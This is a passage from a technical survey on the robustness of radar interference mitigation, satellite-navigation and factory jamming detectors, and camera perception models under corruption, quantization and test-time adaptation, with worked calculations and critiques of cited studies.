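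Hopping needs very little computation, but it needs bandwidth. In a 1.5 GHz band, a single interferer could hit about 115 chirps per frame, and changing frequency for every chirp becomes worse than changing it once per frame. With less than 1.5 GHz and more than 20 interferers, Bazzi and colleagues estimated the probability of three consecutive lost frames at well above 50% for both methods. Assigning separate bands to radars that point in different directions mostly made the results worse, because it left each radar less bandwidth for hopping. All these results come from simulations with settings planned for a future band around 140 GHz.

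A radar can also change frequency only when it detects interference. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar Interference* (Miccoli, Todisco et al., 2026) simulated two such rules. With collision avoidance, the radar listens during the pause between frames and picks a new random frequency if it receives too much power from other radars. With collision detection, it counts damaged chirps during the frame and changes frequency if there are too many. Avoidance was more robust with plenty of bandwidth, and detection was more effective when bandwidth was scarce. Listening fails when two radars' frames coincide, because the radars also pause together and never detect each other. Counting damaged chirps would reveal that overlap, but only after the damage has occurred.

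Pan and colleagues let each radar learn from experience which choices work. It can combine three frequency bands with seven starting times, which gives 21 options. At first all are equally likely. After each frame of 256 chirps, the radar estimates its SINR, converts it to a utility U between 0 and 1, and updates the score z of the option it used:

z ← z + η · U / p

Here p is the radar's probability of choosing that option, and η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by p keeps rarely chosen options from being underweighted. The radar then makes each option's new probability proportional to e^z, apart from a small share reserved for trying other options. Options with little interference gain probability, and the radars settle on different ones without communicating.

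In a simulation with four radars, random choices led to collisions in about 35% of the time-frequency slots. The learning method reduced this to about 3%, and a more elaborate version reduced it to zero. Learning took about ten frames, or 77 milliseconds, during which two cars approaching each other at a combined 260 km/h get 5.5 metres closer. When new cars joined, collisions rose briefly and the radars adapted within three to five frames. Updating 21 scores takes almost no computation compared with the radar's ordinary processing. However, the varying start times create false side peaks on the speed axis. Pan and colleagues leave removing these peaks to more advanced algorithms, and the estimate does not include the computation those would need.

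The method stops working when there are too few options. If more than 21 radars can all disturb one another, at least two must share an option, and Bazzi and colleagues' highway comes close to that number. Pan and colleagues simulated at most eight radars, all using the same method in a given test, and left the probability of detection to future work.

Longman and colleagues did measure detection after mitigation, using a conventional detector in a highway simulation. Random delays between chirps made almost no difference. The simulated radars already had randomly chosen waveforms, so they seldom disturbed each other in the same way for long, whereas Pan and colleagues' radars started out synchronized, so changing their timing could help much more. Giving radars different antenna polarizations suppressed interference by about 15 dB, but reflections change the polarization, and detection improved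 moderately. Separate frequency bands for radars in different positions on the car helped more, until most cars had several radars.

Only the fourth technique kept detection high when a large share of vehicles had radar. It assigns each radar its own slots in time and frequency, so manufacturers would have to agree on a common scheme. The cars would also need synchronized clocks, and Longman and colleagues suggest using satellite navigation for this.

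## Detecting jamming of satellite navigation and industrial networks

A jamming detector's task is to detect interference, and often to identify its type, so that someone can find the transmitter or filter out its signal. In the cases so far, interference disrupted models built for other tasks. For a jamming detector, the unexpected input is a type of interference that was absent from the training data.

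### Why satellite signals are easy to overpower

A satellite navigation receiver, such as a GPS receiver, works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Katie Hunt's CNN article *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) compares the strength of these signals to a couple of light bulbs, and the satellites are more than 20,000 kilometres away. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128 dBm, some 17 dB weaker than the thermal noise in its 2 MHz bandwidth, which is about −111 dBm. The receiver can still use the signal because it knows the code that each satellite sends, a sequence of 1,023 steps that repeats every millisecond. It multiplies the incoming samples by its own copy of the code and sums the results. The satellite's signal accumulates while the noise largely cancels, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to about 15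 dB.

This leaves little protection against a transmitter on the ground. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a 10 mW jammer one kilometre away arrives at about −86 dBm, 42 dB stronger than the satellite signal. If the jamming is spread across the same 2 MHz as the satellite signal, the signal-to-jamming ratio after despreading is about −9 dB, and the receiver loses the satellite.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position or time and reports it as normal. This silent failure spreads to other systems that use the position. Hunt describes ground-proximity warning systems that use a false position and sound "pull up" alarms when the aircraft is at a safe altitude.

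Such interference is now common. Governments in the Baltic region told ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, that jamming had affected nearly 123,000 flights over the area in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April 2025, it affected 27.4% of flights there. A researcher quoted by Hunt in April 2026 estimates that around 900 flights are affected a day. The Baltic figure alone is more than 1,000 a day, so "affected" probably means something different in each count. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports more than 10,000 affected ships in the second quarter of 2025, an eightfold increase on the first quarter.

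### Reading a spectrum snapshot

Classifiers that detect jamming usually work from a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and power shown as brightness. Much of the research on how well they hold up in new conditions comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany. For *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024) sampled a band 100 MHz wide around the main GPS frequency. Each column of the spectrogram comes from a Fourier transform of 1,024 successive samples, about 10 microseconds of signal, and shows the power at 1,024 frequencies roughly 0.1 MHz apart. A full snapshot has 34 columns.

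Without interference, the spectrogram is nearly uniform because the satellite signals are weaker than the background noise. A steady tone appears as a thin line parallel to the time axis. Pulsed interference fills some columns and leaves others dark, while noise jamming brightens a broad band of frequencies. A chirp appears as a slanted line, or as a smear if it crosses the band within a single column.

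The researchers took ResNet18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and gave it a new last layer with seven outputs, one for each of six types of interference and one for no interference. A single column was almost enough to recognize the type, but estimating the interference's bandwidth required all 34 columns.

### New places, receivers and jammers

Because jamming is illegal, researchers need special permission or a closed building to record it. Heublein and colleagues used an indoor hall of 1,320 square metres, with a signal generator at one end and an antenna at the other. They moved large absorbing walls between recordings to change the signal reflections, and collected 42,592 snapshots. Two later studies by overlapping teams added recordings from motorways and an outdoor test range. The table compares accuracy in matched and changed conditions in all three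 studies.

| Change between training and test | Matched conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Interference bandwidths absent from training | 99.88% | 96.15% |
| Open hall paired with a heavily walled layout | 100% | 34% |
| The same pair, with training and test exchanged | 100% | 97% |
| Indoor hall to motorway | 99.9% | "ineffective" |
| One outdoor test area to another | nearly 99% | "substantial" drop |

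Scores fell by less than four points with the new bandwidths, but by up to 66 when walls were rearranged. Heublein and colleagues attribute the low scores to walls that completely absorbed the signal in those layouts. But a network trained and tested within the walled layout scored 100%, so its snapshots must still have contained evidence of the interference type. The drop therefore comes mostly from a mismatch between the model and the new layout, unless the network trained there had learned peculiarities of that one recording session.

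The motorway recordings come from Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*. The team mounted a sensor station on a motorway bridge as a kind of speed trap for jammers, which can hide a lorry from satellite-based toll collection. Their 99.9% looks better than it is. The first motorway dataset contains 197,574 snapshots without interference and 253 with it, so a program that always answered "no interference" would be right 99.87% of the time. A more informative measure is the F2 score:

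F2 = 5 · P · R / (4 · P + R)

Here P is the share of alarms that are correct, and R, which counts for more, is the share of interference that the model detects. The best model reached 0.95.

The team also placed two different antennas side by side in the hall and found that the same chirp produced a different pattern with each. Testing on any dataset other than the one used for training reduced accuracy significantly. The 2024 paper had mentioned, without showing results, that a network trained indoors worked well outdoors in a place without echoes. The motorway result contradicts this, but the cause is hard to identify because the surroundings, the jammers and the receiver all changed at once.

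A network trained on all the datasets together reached about 91%, so varied training data helped. Another remedy, pseudo-labelling, reduces the labelling work by training four networks on a few labelled snapshots and having them vote on the labels of the rest. When all four networks agreed on a label in the hall recordings, it was correct 99.98% of the time. On the motorway data, with a tenth of the snapshots labelled, the networks mostly predicted "no interference", presumably because they had too few examples of anything else.

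For *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026), Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues recorded interference outdoors at an event on the island of Andøya where the authorities permit jamming. They compared 17 network designs in two areas, around a village community house and in a car park. The near-perfect scores within one area did not carry over to the other, though both belonged to the same campaign.

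They also estimated how much harm each interferer does, which an alarm alone does not reveal. Receivers express signal quality as C/N₀, the signal power divided by the noise power per hertz. With interference it becomes approximately

(C/N₀)_eff = 1 / ( 1/(C/N₀) + (J/C) · κ )

where J/C is the interference power divided by the signal power, and κ measures how far their spectra overlap after the receiver's filter. Suppose C/N₀ is 45 dB-Hz (decibels relative to 1 Hz) and the interference is 10,000 times stronger than the signal but spread evenly over 20 MHz. Then κ is about 1 / 20,000,000, and C/N₀ falls to about 33 dB-Hz, a loss of 12 dB. If the filter blocks the interference entirely, κ is zero and there is no loss, although a detector with a wider view of the spectrum would still raise an alarm.

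### Letting a model answer "unknown"

Most classifiers for satellite interference are closed-set, according to *SPOC-Net* (2026). Like the modulation classifier, they must assign even a new kind of jammer to a type on their list. Several jammers at once cause a similar problem, because six types can occur in 63 combinations and a classifier that treats each combination as a separate type needs training examples of all of them. The Andøya team instead used an object detector to draw a box around each interferer in the spectrogram, then classified the boxes one by one.

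In open-set recognition, a system can answer "unknown" when an out-of-distribution detector scores an input above some threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer familiar inputs but misses more new ones. In a constructed example, scores centre on 0 for familiar snapshots and on 2 for new kinds of interference, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 wrongly rejects 15.9% of familiar snapshots and misses 15.9% of the new kinds. Raising it to 2.33 cuts wrong rejections to 1% but misses 63% of the new kinds. Reducing both errors requires a score that separates the two groups better. Engineers can measure wrong rejections on data they already have, but they can only estimate misses, by withholding some known types of interference from training and hoping that future jammers will be about as unfamiliar.

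### Jamming on a factory network

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-set jamming detector for factories where small Wi-Fi sensors report values such as vibration. If a jammer blocks a report of abnormal vibration, a machine may keep running until it breaks. The detector uses channel state information (CSI), which the sensors already compute for incoming packets, so it needs no additional radio. It examines windows of 32 packets, which take eight seconds to arrive.

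Each sensor runs a network with only 1,362 parameters, which takes 9.4 milliseconds on a microcontroller and passes suspicious windows to a stronger computer nearby. That computer runs a classifier with four answers: normal, constant jamming, sweeping jamming and pulsed jamming. It also computes three measures of unfamiliarity:

- Reconstruction: generative networks trained on familiar data rebuild the window, and the system measures how much the classifier's answer changes between the original and the rebuilt version.
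- Energy: this is −log Σ exp(z/T), where z stands for the classifier's raw score for each type and T is a constant. It is high when no type gets a high score.
- Distance: this is how far the window's features inside the classifier lie from the average of the nearest known type.

The system scales the measures to between 0 and 1 and averages them. Windows with very poor reconstruction count as unknown regardless of the average. The system sets all thresholds using only familiar data.

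The test included 15 combinations of timing and waveform left out of training. Energy alone identified only 8.4% of this unseen jamming as unknown, because the classifier assigned much of it to a known type with high confidence. Distance alone identified 57.2%, reconstruction alone 94.1%, and all three together 97.1%. However, the combination also misclassified 6.6% of the known jamming as unknown.

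The 97.1% understates how much of the unseen jamming raised an alarm, because jamming mislabeled as a known type still raises one. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the system mislabeled about 2.5% of unseen jamming windows as a known type and passed only about 0.3% as normal. It raised an alarm on all known jamming and on 0.4% of normal windows. Two older jamming detectors, which the team rebuilt for the same data, detected over 99% of the known jamming but only 44.8% and 55.9% of the unseen kinds.

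The data are more than 815,000 windows of real recordings, so they avoid the weakness that Bouferroum and colleagues had found in CSI with simulated noise. But the recordings come from one laboratory with fixed sensors and a single model of jammer. The unseen jamming changed the timing or waveform but not the location, and a change of location hurt the satellite classifiers most. Bouferroum and colleagues accept that each factory would have to calibrate its own thresholds. They also warn that bursts shorter than 100 milliseconds may not disturb an eight-second window enough to trigger an alarm.

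The paper's claim that the system resists deliberate evasion needs a qualification. At a moderate strength, the strongest published attack on CSI models got less than 5% of windows past the whole system undetected, averaged over several kinds of jamming. At the highest strength tested, it made the small network on the sensor discard 57.9% of windows with sweeping jamming. Bouferroum and colleagues regard this as harmless because the stronger computer would have caught nearly all of them, but that computer never receives the windows that the sensor discards. They also argue that jamming strong enough to damage the link would be caught, but this remains untested because they altered stored CSI and did not transmit the attack.

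### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if jamming is rare. Suppose a receiver is jammed for one minute in every 1,000, and its detector catches 99% of jammed minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 minutes, 100 are jammed and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

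p · d / ( p · d + (1 − p) · f )

where p is the share of time with jamming, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With CITADEL's figures for known jamming, a d of 100% and an f of 0.4%, the share rises to 20%.

CITADEL also makes a decision on a new window with each packet, four times a second, so a sensor that is never jammed would still trigger about 58 false alarms an hour. These would come in clusters because successive windows share 31 of their 32 packets. An operator could merge each cluster into one alarm, but a factory with a hundred sensors would still have many to check.

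Lowering f helps much more than raising d. If the alarm required agreement from a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors, f would fall to 0.01%, d would fall only to 98%, and about 91% of alarms would be real. But independence is hard to achieve. In CITADEL's tests, movement in the room caused most of the sensors' false triggers, and a person walking past could disturb several sensors at once.

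The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared that frequent false alarms would also desensitize pilots to warnings and make them lose trust in critical safety systems.

### Navigating after an alarm

An alarm doesn't restore an aircraft's position, but crews can turn to inertial sensors, radar and ground-based transmitters. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the air traffic organization EUROCONTROL published a joint action plan on satellite navigation interference in March 2026. MD80.it's *EASA ed EUROCONTROL organizzano un workshop sul GNSS interference Action Plan europeo* (2026) reports that pilots and controllers discussed standard phrases and realistic simulator training at a workshop on the plan in July. Industry representatives presented changes to aircraft electronics, and the participants supported more robust alternatives for positioning.

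A car or delivery drone has fewer options. Its inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and software adds these up to track the vehicle's movement from its last known position. Small errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error b causes a position error of ½ · b · t² after time t. A gyroscope that drifts at a rate ω tilts the vehicle's estimate of which way is down. Part of gravity g then looks like acceleration, which causes a position error of about g · ω · t³ / 6. The table uses plausible values for inexpensive sensors.

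| Time without satellites | Accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² | Gyroscope drift of 10° per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

Inertial sensors alone can track a car's position through a short tunnel or past a single jammer, but not through ten minutes of jamming. Counting wheel rotations slows the growth of the position error, because the error then depends on the distance travelled. If the measured speed is 1% too high, the position is off by 10 metres after a kilometre, and a heading error of one degree adds 17 metres of sideways error.

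A camera can help in two ways. Software can estimate motion by comparing successive pictures, but the errors in these estimates also accumulate. Or it can match landmarks to a stored map, which gives a fresh position each time and stops the error from growing, but only if the landmarks are visible and the map is up to date. Jamming has also led developers of military drones to put image recognition on board, because the drones can't rely on a radio link.

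Most alarms may be false, so a vehicle that switched off satellite navigation at every alarm would often replace a good position with a drifting one. It can instead give the satellite position less weight and compare it with data from its other sensors. This comparison also catches some failures that spectrum classifiers are not designed to detect. When Heublein and colleagues drove with a jammer and a smartphone in the same car, the phone kept reporting its last position instead of an error. Checking the reported position against wheel rotation is enough to detect this failure, because the wheels keep turning while the position stays fixed.

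Spoofing is harder to recover from than jamming. Navigation software continually corrects its inertial estimate with satellite positions, so false positions may already have shifted the estimate by the time an alarm sounds. The vehicle then has to return to an estimate from before the spoofing began and recalculate its path from there, which it can do only if it has kept the sensor readings since that point.

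## Camera perception on small devices in bad conditions

A vehicle that has lost its satellite position relies more on its cameras, but fog, darkness and dirt on the lens degrade their images. The recognition model often runs on a small computer next to the camera, so engineers compress it to fit. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the compression as well as on these conditions.

### How bad conditions change a picture

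Fog mixes the light from an object with light that water droplets scatter into the camera. A standard formula for the brightness of a pixel is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. When visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian who is 40 levels darker than the background in clear air, on a scale of 0 to 255, is 9 levels darker at 50 metres in this fog and 2 levels darker at 100. If the camera's noise is about 3 levels, the pedestrian at 50 metres still stands out, and a model that misses them was probably trained on images with stronger contrast. At 100 metres, noise hides most of the outline, so the main problem is lost information.

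The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about 1% if the average is 10,000, but by about 10% if low light reduces the average to 100. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies this noise along with the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but causes motion blur. If a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view turns at 30 degrees per second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears each point over about 17 pixels.

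Rain adds bright streaks, and drops on the lens blur patches of the picture. Compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a small or distant object's appearance. A faulty sensor may produce dead pixels or stripes.

Some faults do not show in any single picture. *FaultGene* (2026) runs driving software on real computing hardware and disturbs its inputs. It delays the timestamps of sensor data, treats long delays as dropped frames, and shifts the recorded position and angle of the sensors. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a picture that old misplaces a stationary obstacle by 2 metres relative to the car.

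The processor can also corrupt the features computed from a good picture. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) studied this in a network split between a device and a server. They trained a small classifier on the server to sort incoming features into clean, corrupted by a hardware fault, and manipulated by an attacker. The distinction matters because a faulty device needs a self-test or repair, while a manipulated input should be rejected. In the best configuration, the classifier reached an F1 score of 97.84% and added 31.07% to the computation. They simulated the faults in software.

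### ImageNet-C and its error score

Many tests on corrupted images follow the design of ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to images from ImageNet, a standard object recognition dataset. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

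Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption, the corruption error (CE) is

CE = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually given as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

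Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 75%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90%. The CE is the ratio of their sums, 260/370, or 70%. The relative CE is the same ratio after subtracting each model's error rate on clean pictures from each of its error rates in fog. If the clean error rates are 24% and 44%, the sums become 140 and 150, and the relative CE is 93%. The model makes 30% fewer errors in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error rate almost as much as it raises AlexNet's.

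Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its lead was considerably smaller on corrupted pictures, where its mCE was 76.7%. They concluded that the newer networks were more accurate but hardly more robust relative to their clean accuracy.

### Crowd-counting cameras in 2026

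*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for cameras at public gatherings, covers more of the path from scene to model. It applies 23 corruptions at three severities to 2,432 test pictures from four datasets and compares 26 models that count people. For each model, it measures how much the average counting error rises above its level on clean pictures.

Blur in the distant part of the scene did the most damage, raising the error by 99% on average. Overexposed highlights raised it by 86%, haze by 84% and Gaussian noise by 82%. A cast shadow raised it by only 12%. For every model, the most harmful group of corruptions was either caused by weather or introduced between the lens and the computer. Adding distracting objects or hiding part of the crowd did less harm.

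The most accurate model on clean pictures was also the most accurate on corrupted ones in only one of the four datasets. The model with the smallest typical relative increase in error, 12.2%, did not have the lowest error on corrupted pictures in any dataset, because its error on clean pictures was higher.

In four models that mark each person's position, image corruption reduced recall (the share of people found) by 0.052 on average, but reduced precision (the share of marks that are correct) by only 0.013. The added errors were therefore mostly missed people rather than false marks, so a low count could result from a poor image as well as a small crowd.

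Seven of the corruptions remove people from view or move them, so Hasan and Peng adjusted the correct counts to avoid penalizing models for not counting people who were no longer in the picture. All the corruptions are synthetic, and the benchmark does not combine them, although darkness, blur and compression often occur together.

### Generated fog on a lane-following robot

*LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (Pasandideh and Rettberg, 2026) tests a lane-following model on AI-generated pictures of bad conditions. The model, a ResNet-18 trained on normal pictures, estimates the coordinates of the lane's centre. The test pictures are based on 796 that a small JetBot robot recorded on a physical track. A language model wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults, the image generator Stable Diffusion redrew the pictures to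 match them, and another model, CLIP, checked each result against its description. This produced a dataset of about 350,000 pictures.

The evaluation covered 460 fault scenarios, with detailed results for low light, rain and fog. In the worst fog scenario, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.209, 99% higher than the 0.105 on normal pictures, and only 31.0% of predictions were within 0.10 of the correct position. In all three conditions, 66% to 75% of predictions were still within 0.20. These errors are in normalized picture coordinates, so they do not translate directly into distance on the track.

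The 99% increase is hard to reconcile with another result from the same test. R², which measures how much of the variation in the lane's position the model explains, fell only from about 0.85 to 0.755. It is calculated as

R² = 1 − RMSE² / (variance of the true positions)

If the true positions varied equally in both tests, this fall in R² would correspond to an increase in RMSE of about 28%. A 99% increase would have reduced R² to about 0.4. So the two tests probably used different mixtures of lane positions or calculated the error differently, and the fog alone may have done less harm than the doubling suggests. The 31.0% has no exact baseline, because Pasandideh and Rettberg state only that most predictions on normal pictures had an error below 0.10.

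The image generator may also have moved the lane. Stable Diffusion redraws the whole picture, and the CLIP check compares the result with a description of the fault, not with the lane's original position. If the lane moved, the model would be marked wrong for following it. Hasan and Peng's adjusted counts avoid this kind of error.

The worst scenario was called "slight fog", while another fog scenario was among the mildest, so the names do not indicate severity. The test also scored each picture separately, so it does not show whether the robot would have left its track. Several poor estimates in a row are more dangerous than the same number scattered over a drive.

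### Storing a model with fewer bits

Researchers usually train neural networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantization stores the numbers with fewer bits, often eight, to save memory and sometimes time and energy. A simple version for values that are never negative is

q = round(x / s), limited to the range 0 to 255

where s is the step size. If the largest expected value is 5.1, s is 0.02. A value of 1.234 becomes 62, which stands for 1.24. A value of 7.0 is outside the range and becomes 255, which stands for 5.1.

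Engineers choose the range by running sample pictures through the network, a process called calibration. If those pictures are all clean, a noisy picture may produce values outside the range.

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) measured the effect on five sizes of YOLO12, a network that draws boxes around objects. The table shows the smallest and largest. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the network finds objects and places their boxes. The scores under noise and blur are calculated from the percentage drops the paper reports.

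| Model | Clean | Light noise | Medium noise | Medium blur | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 32-bit | 0.405 | 0.306 | 0.165 | 0.352 | 3.8 ms |
| Smallest, 8-bit | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.289 | 2.6 ms |
| Largest, 32-bit | 0.551 | 0.490 | 0.401 | 0.486 | 61.3 ms |
| Largest, 8-bit | 0.520 | 0.455 | 0.340 | 0.442 | 18.4 ms |

At every size, the 8-bit models lost a larger share of their clean score to noise than their 32-bit versions did. Blur showed no such pattern, and two of the five 8-bit models lost a clearly smaller share to it than their 32-bit versions. Network size mattered more than precision. The medium-sized 8-bit model scored about 0.31 under medium noise, nearly twice the score of the smallest 32-bit model, and took 6.9 milliseconds per image.

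Calibrating with a mixture of clean and degraded images helped little. For the largest model, it reduced the loss under medium noise from 34.7% to 28.1% but lowered the score on clean images from 0.520 to 0.503. For the smaller models, it usually changed almost nothing, and in one case it increased the loss from light noise.

A 16-bit version scored almost the same as the 32-bit version. It was slightly faster than the 8-bit version at every size, although Karimov and colleagues describe 8-bit numbers as the fastest option. These times come from a desktop graphics card, so the order could differ on an edge device.

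Hasan and Peng compared the same formats on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. Eight-bit models ran 0.72 to 2.26 times as fast as 16-bit ones and used 44% to 110% as much energy. The slow cases tended to have many extra steps to convert numbers between formats or arrangements, or operations that stayed at higher precision.

Hasan and Peng found that switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers did not consistently improve or worsen robustness. It reduced the relative damage from corruption in 60 of 104 combinations of model and dataset and increased it in 44, a split that could easily be chance. The typical change was 1.91 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for 16-bit numbers. An engineer therefore can't assume that the 8-bit version will behave like the tested original, or that it will be worse. Hasan and Peng measured accuracy on a data-centre processor and only speed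 and energy on the Jetson, using separately compiled versions of each model.

Other kinds of compression can reduce or improve robustness. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) compressed three image classifiers in 15 ways and tested them on small-image versions of ImageNet-C. Each original model's mCE was set to 100 as the baseline for its compressed versions. Plain 8-bit conversion raised the average mCE to 105.5 on the ten-class dataset and 109.0 on the hundred-class one. Combining pruning, which removes weak connections, with training that simulates 8-bit arithmetic instead lowered the average to 88.8 and 97.3, and made the models 5.6 times smaller.

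This improvement may come from the further training in the combined method rather than from compression itself. Average accuracy on clean ten-class pictures also rose from 85.2% to 88.2%, so the clean error fell by about a fifth, more than the corruption error did. Training the original models further without compression might have brought a similar gain, and would have made a fairer baseline.

### Adapting the model while it is in use

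Test-time adaptation tries to correct for bad conditions on the device, without labels. A common version works through the network's normalization layers. For each feature x, such a layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

During training, the network stores a typical mean μ and standard deviation σ, and learns the scale γ and the offset β (unrelated to fog density). Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog changes them to 3 and 1. A value of 4 is now one standard deviation above average, but with the stored values, the layer would treat it as half a standard deviation below average.

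The best-known method, Tent, proceeds as follows:

1. Pass a batch of new pictures through the network, and use the batch's own μ and σ in each normalization layer.
2. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p · ln p, where p is the probability given to each class.
3. Calculate how each γ and β affects the average entropy, and change them slightly to reduce it.
4. Keep the new values and continue with the next batch.

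Entropy measures uncertainty. With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% give 0.33. The method assumes that a more certain network is more often right. Step 1 can be used alone and needs no training. Step 3 needs gradients, so the device must keep intermediate results from many layers in memory.

*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) measures the time and memory needed to adapt a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on a Jetson Orin Nano, whose processors share 7.31 gibibytes of memory. Methods that use gradients fit in memory only with batches of up to 16 pictures, and a camera that delivers ten pictures per second needs 1.6 seconds to fill a batch of 16. Methods that replace the gradients with a second pass through the network took about twice as long as running it without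 adaptation. The paper's method needs only one pass, and its local correction added 0.17 megabytes of memory when it overwrote existing values. Storing a corrected copy instead took 37 megabytes at a batch size of 16.

In *Tempora*'s test with a small image classifier, ordinary inference took 487 milliseconds per batch on a Raspberry Pi 5 and 1.5 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Gradient-based adaptation takes several times as long as inference, or 1.3 to 3.0 seconds per batch on the Pi. In that time, a vehicle may leave the tunnel or fog bank to which the model is adapting.

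Researchers report energy less often than time. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) measured it on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson, but for training a network's final layer with labelled pictures rather than for test-time adaptation. The energy for test-time adaptation can be roughly estimated by assuming that power stays the same, so that energy rises in proportion to time. A second pass would then double the energy in *LQA*'s phone example to 5.4 joules per picture.

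### When adaptation makes the model worse

Small batches give unreliable statistics. The error in the mean of n independent values is about σ/√n, where σ is their standard deviation, so it is about σ/8 for 64 values but σ/2 for four. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 16 of them may contain little more information than one.

Unbalanced classes cause a different error. Suppose a feature averages +1 for cars and −1 for everything else, and the training data had equal numbers of both. On a motorway, a batch may contain only cars, so its mean is +1. Subtracting this mean moves the cars to 0, and the network loses the evidence that they are cars, which a larger batch from the same road would not fix.

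Minimizing entropy can also reinforce errors. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 60%, raising it to 90% reduces the entropy just as it would for the right class. The changed γ and β then affect predictions for later pictures. In the extreme case, the network gives every picture the same answer with complete confidence, which brings the entropy to zero, its lowest possible value.

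Adaptation can also reduce accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *NEO* (2025) describes a case with ResNet-50 in which every other adaptation method in the comparison did so. The paper's own method, which re-centres the network's internal features without gradient steps, improved accuracy.

Engineers can limit these risks by mixing the stored statistics with those of the batch, for example in a ratio of four to one, so that an odd batch has less influence. They can also use networks that normalize each picture separately, as most vision transformers do, and so do not depend on batch statistics. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* describes a method that adapts to one picture at a time, which also removes the wait for a batch.

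Entropy minimization methods such as ETA skip pictures with uncertain predictions. SAR does this too, and restores the original model if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. Neither check reliably detects a few confidently wrong predictions, because correct predictions can have equally low entropy. An engineer could also store some labelled pictures on the device and test the model on them after each update. A sharp drop in accuracy would reveal a collapse, but good results on stored daytime pictures would not prove that the model had adapted correctly to fog.

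### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can supply information missing from the camera image if the same condition does not affect it in the same way. An infrared camera detects heat, so it works in darkness, but dense fog weakens its signal too. Radar passes through fog much better but is subject to interference from other cars.

GuardAI, an EU-funded project running from October 2024 to September 2027, is developing such combinations for drones and connected vehicles, along with defences against attacks. In *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026) describe the project's aims as robust perception within the limits of edge hardware, and detection of attacks and abnormal conditions. When full recovery isn't possible, they want the system to fail in predictable and controllable ways. They call the report an initial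 version with early baselines.

*Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) reports first results, including a test of vehicle detection in drone images from a colour camera and an infrared camera, each with its own detector. If a colour box and an infrared box overlap by more than 50% (their shared area divided by their combined area), the infrared box replaces the colour one.

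| Sensors | No added noise | Gaussian noise | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 39.87% | 16.23% | 41% |
| Colour and infrared | 53.31% | 20.89% | 39% |

The scores are mAP, as in the YOLO12 test, but expressed as percentages. Adding the infrared camera raised the score in both conditions, but the gain shrank from 13.4 points to 4.7. The combined system lost about the same share of its score as the colour camera alone, so the infrared camera improved accuracy but not robustness in relative terms.

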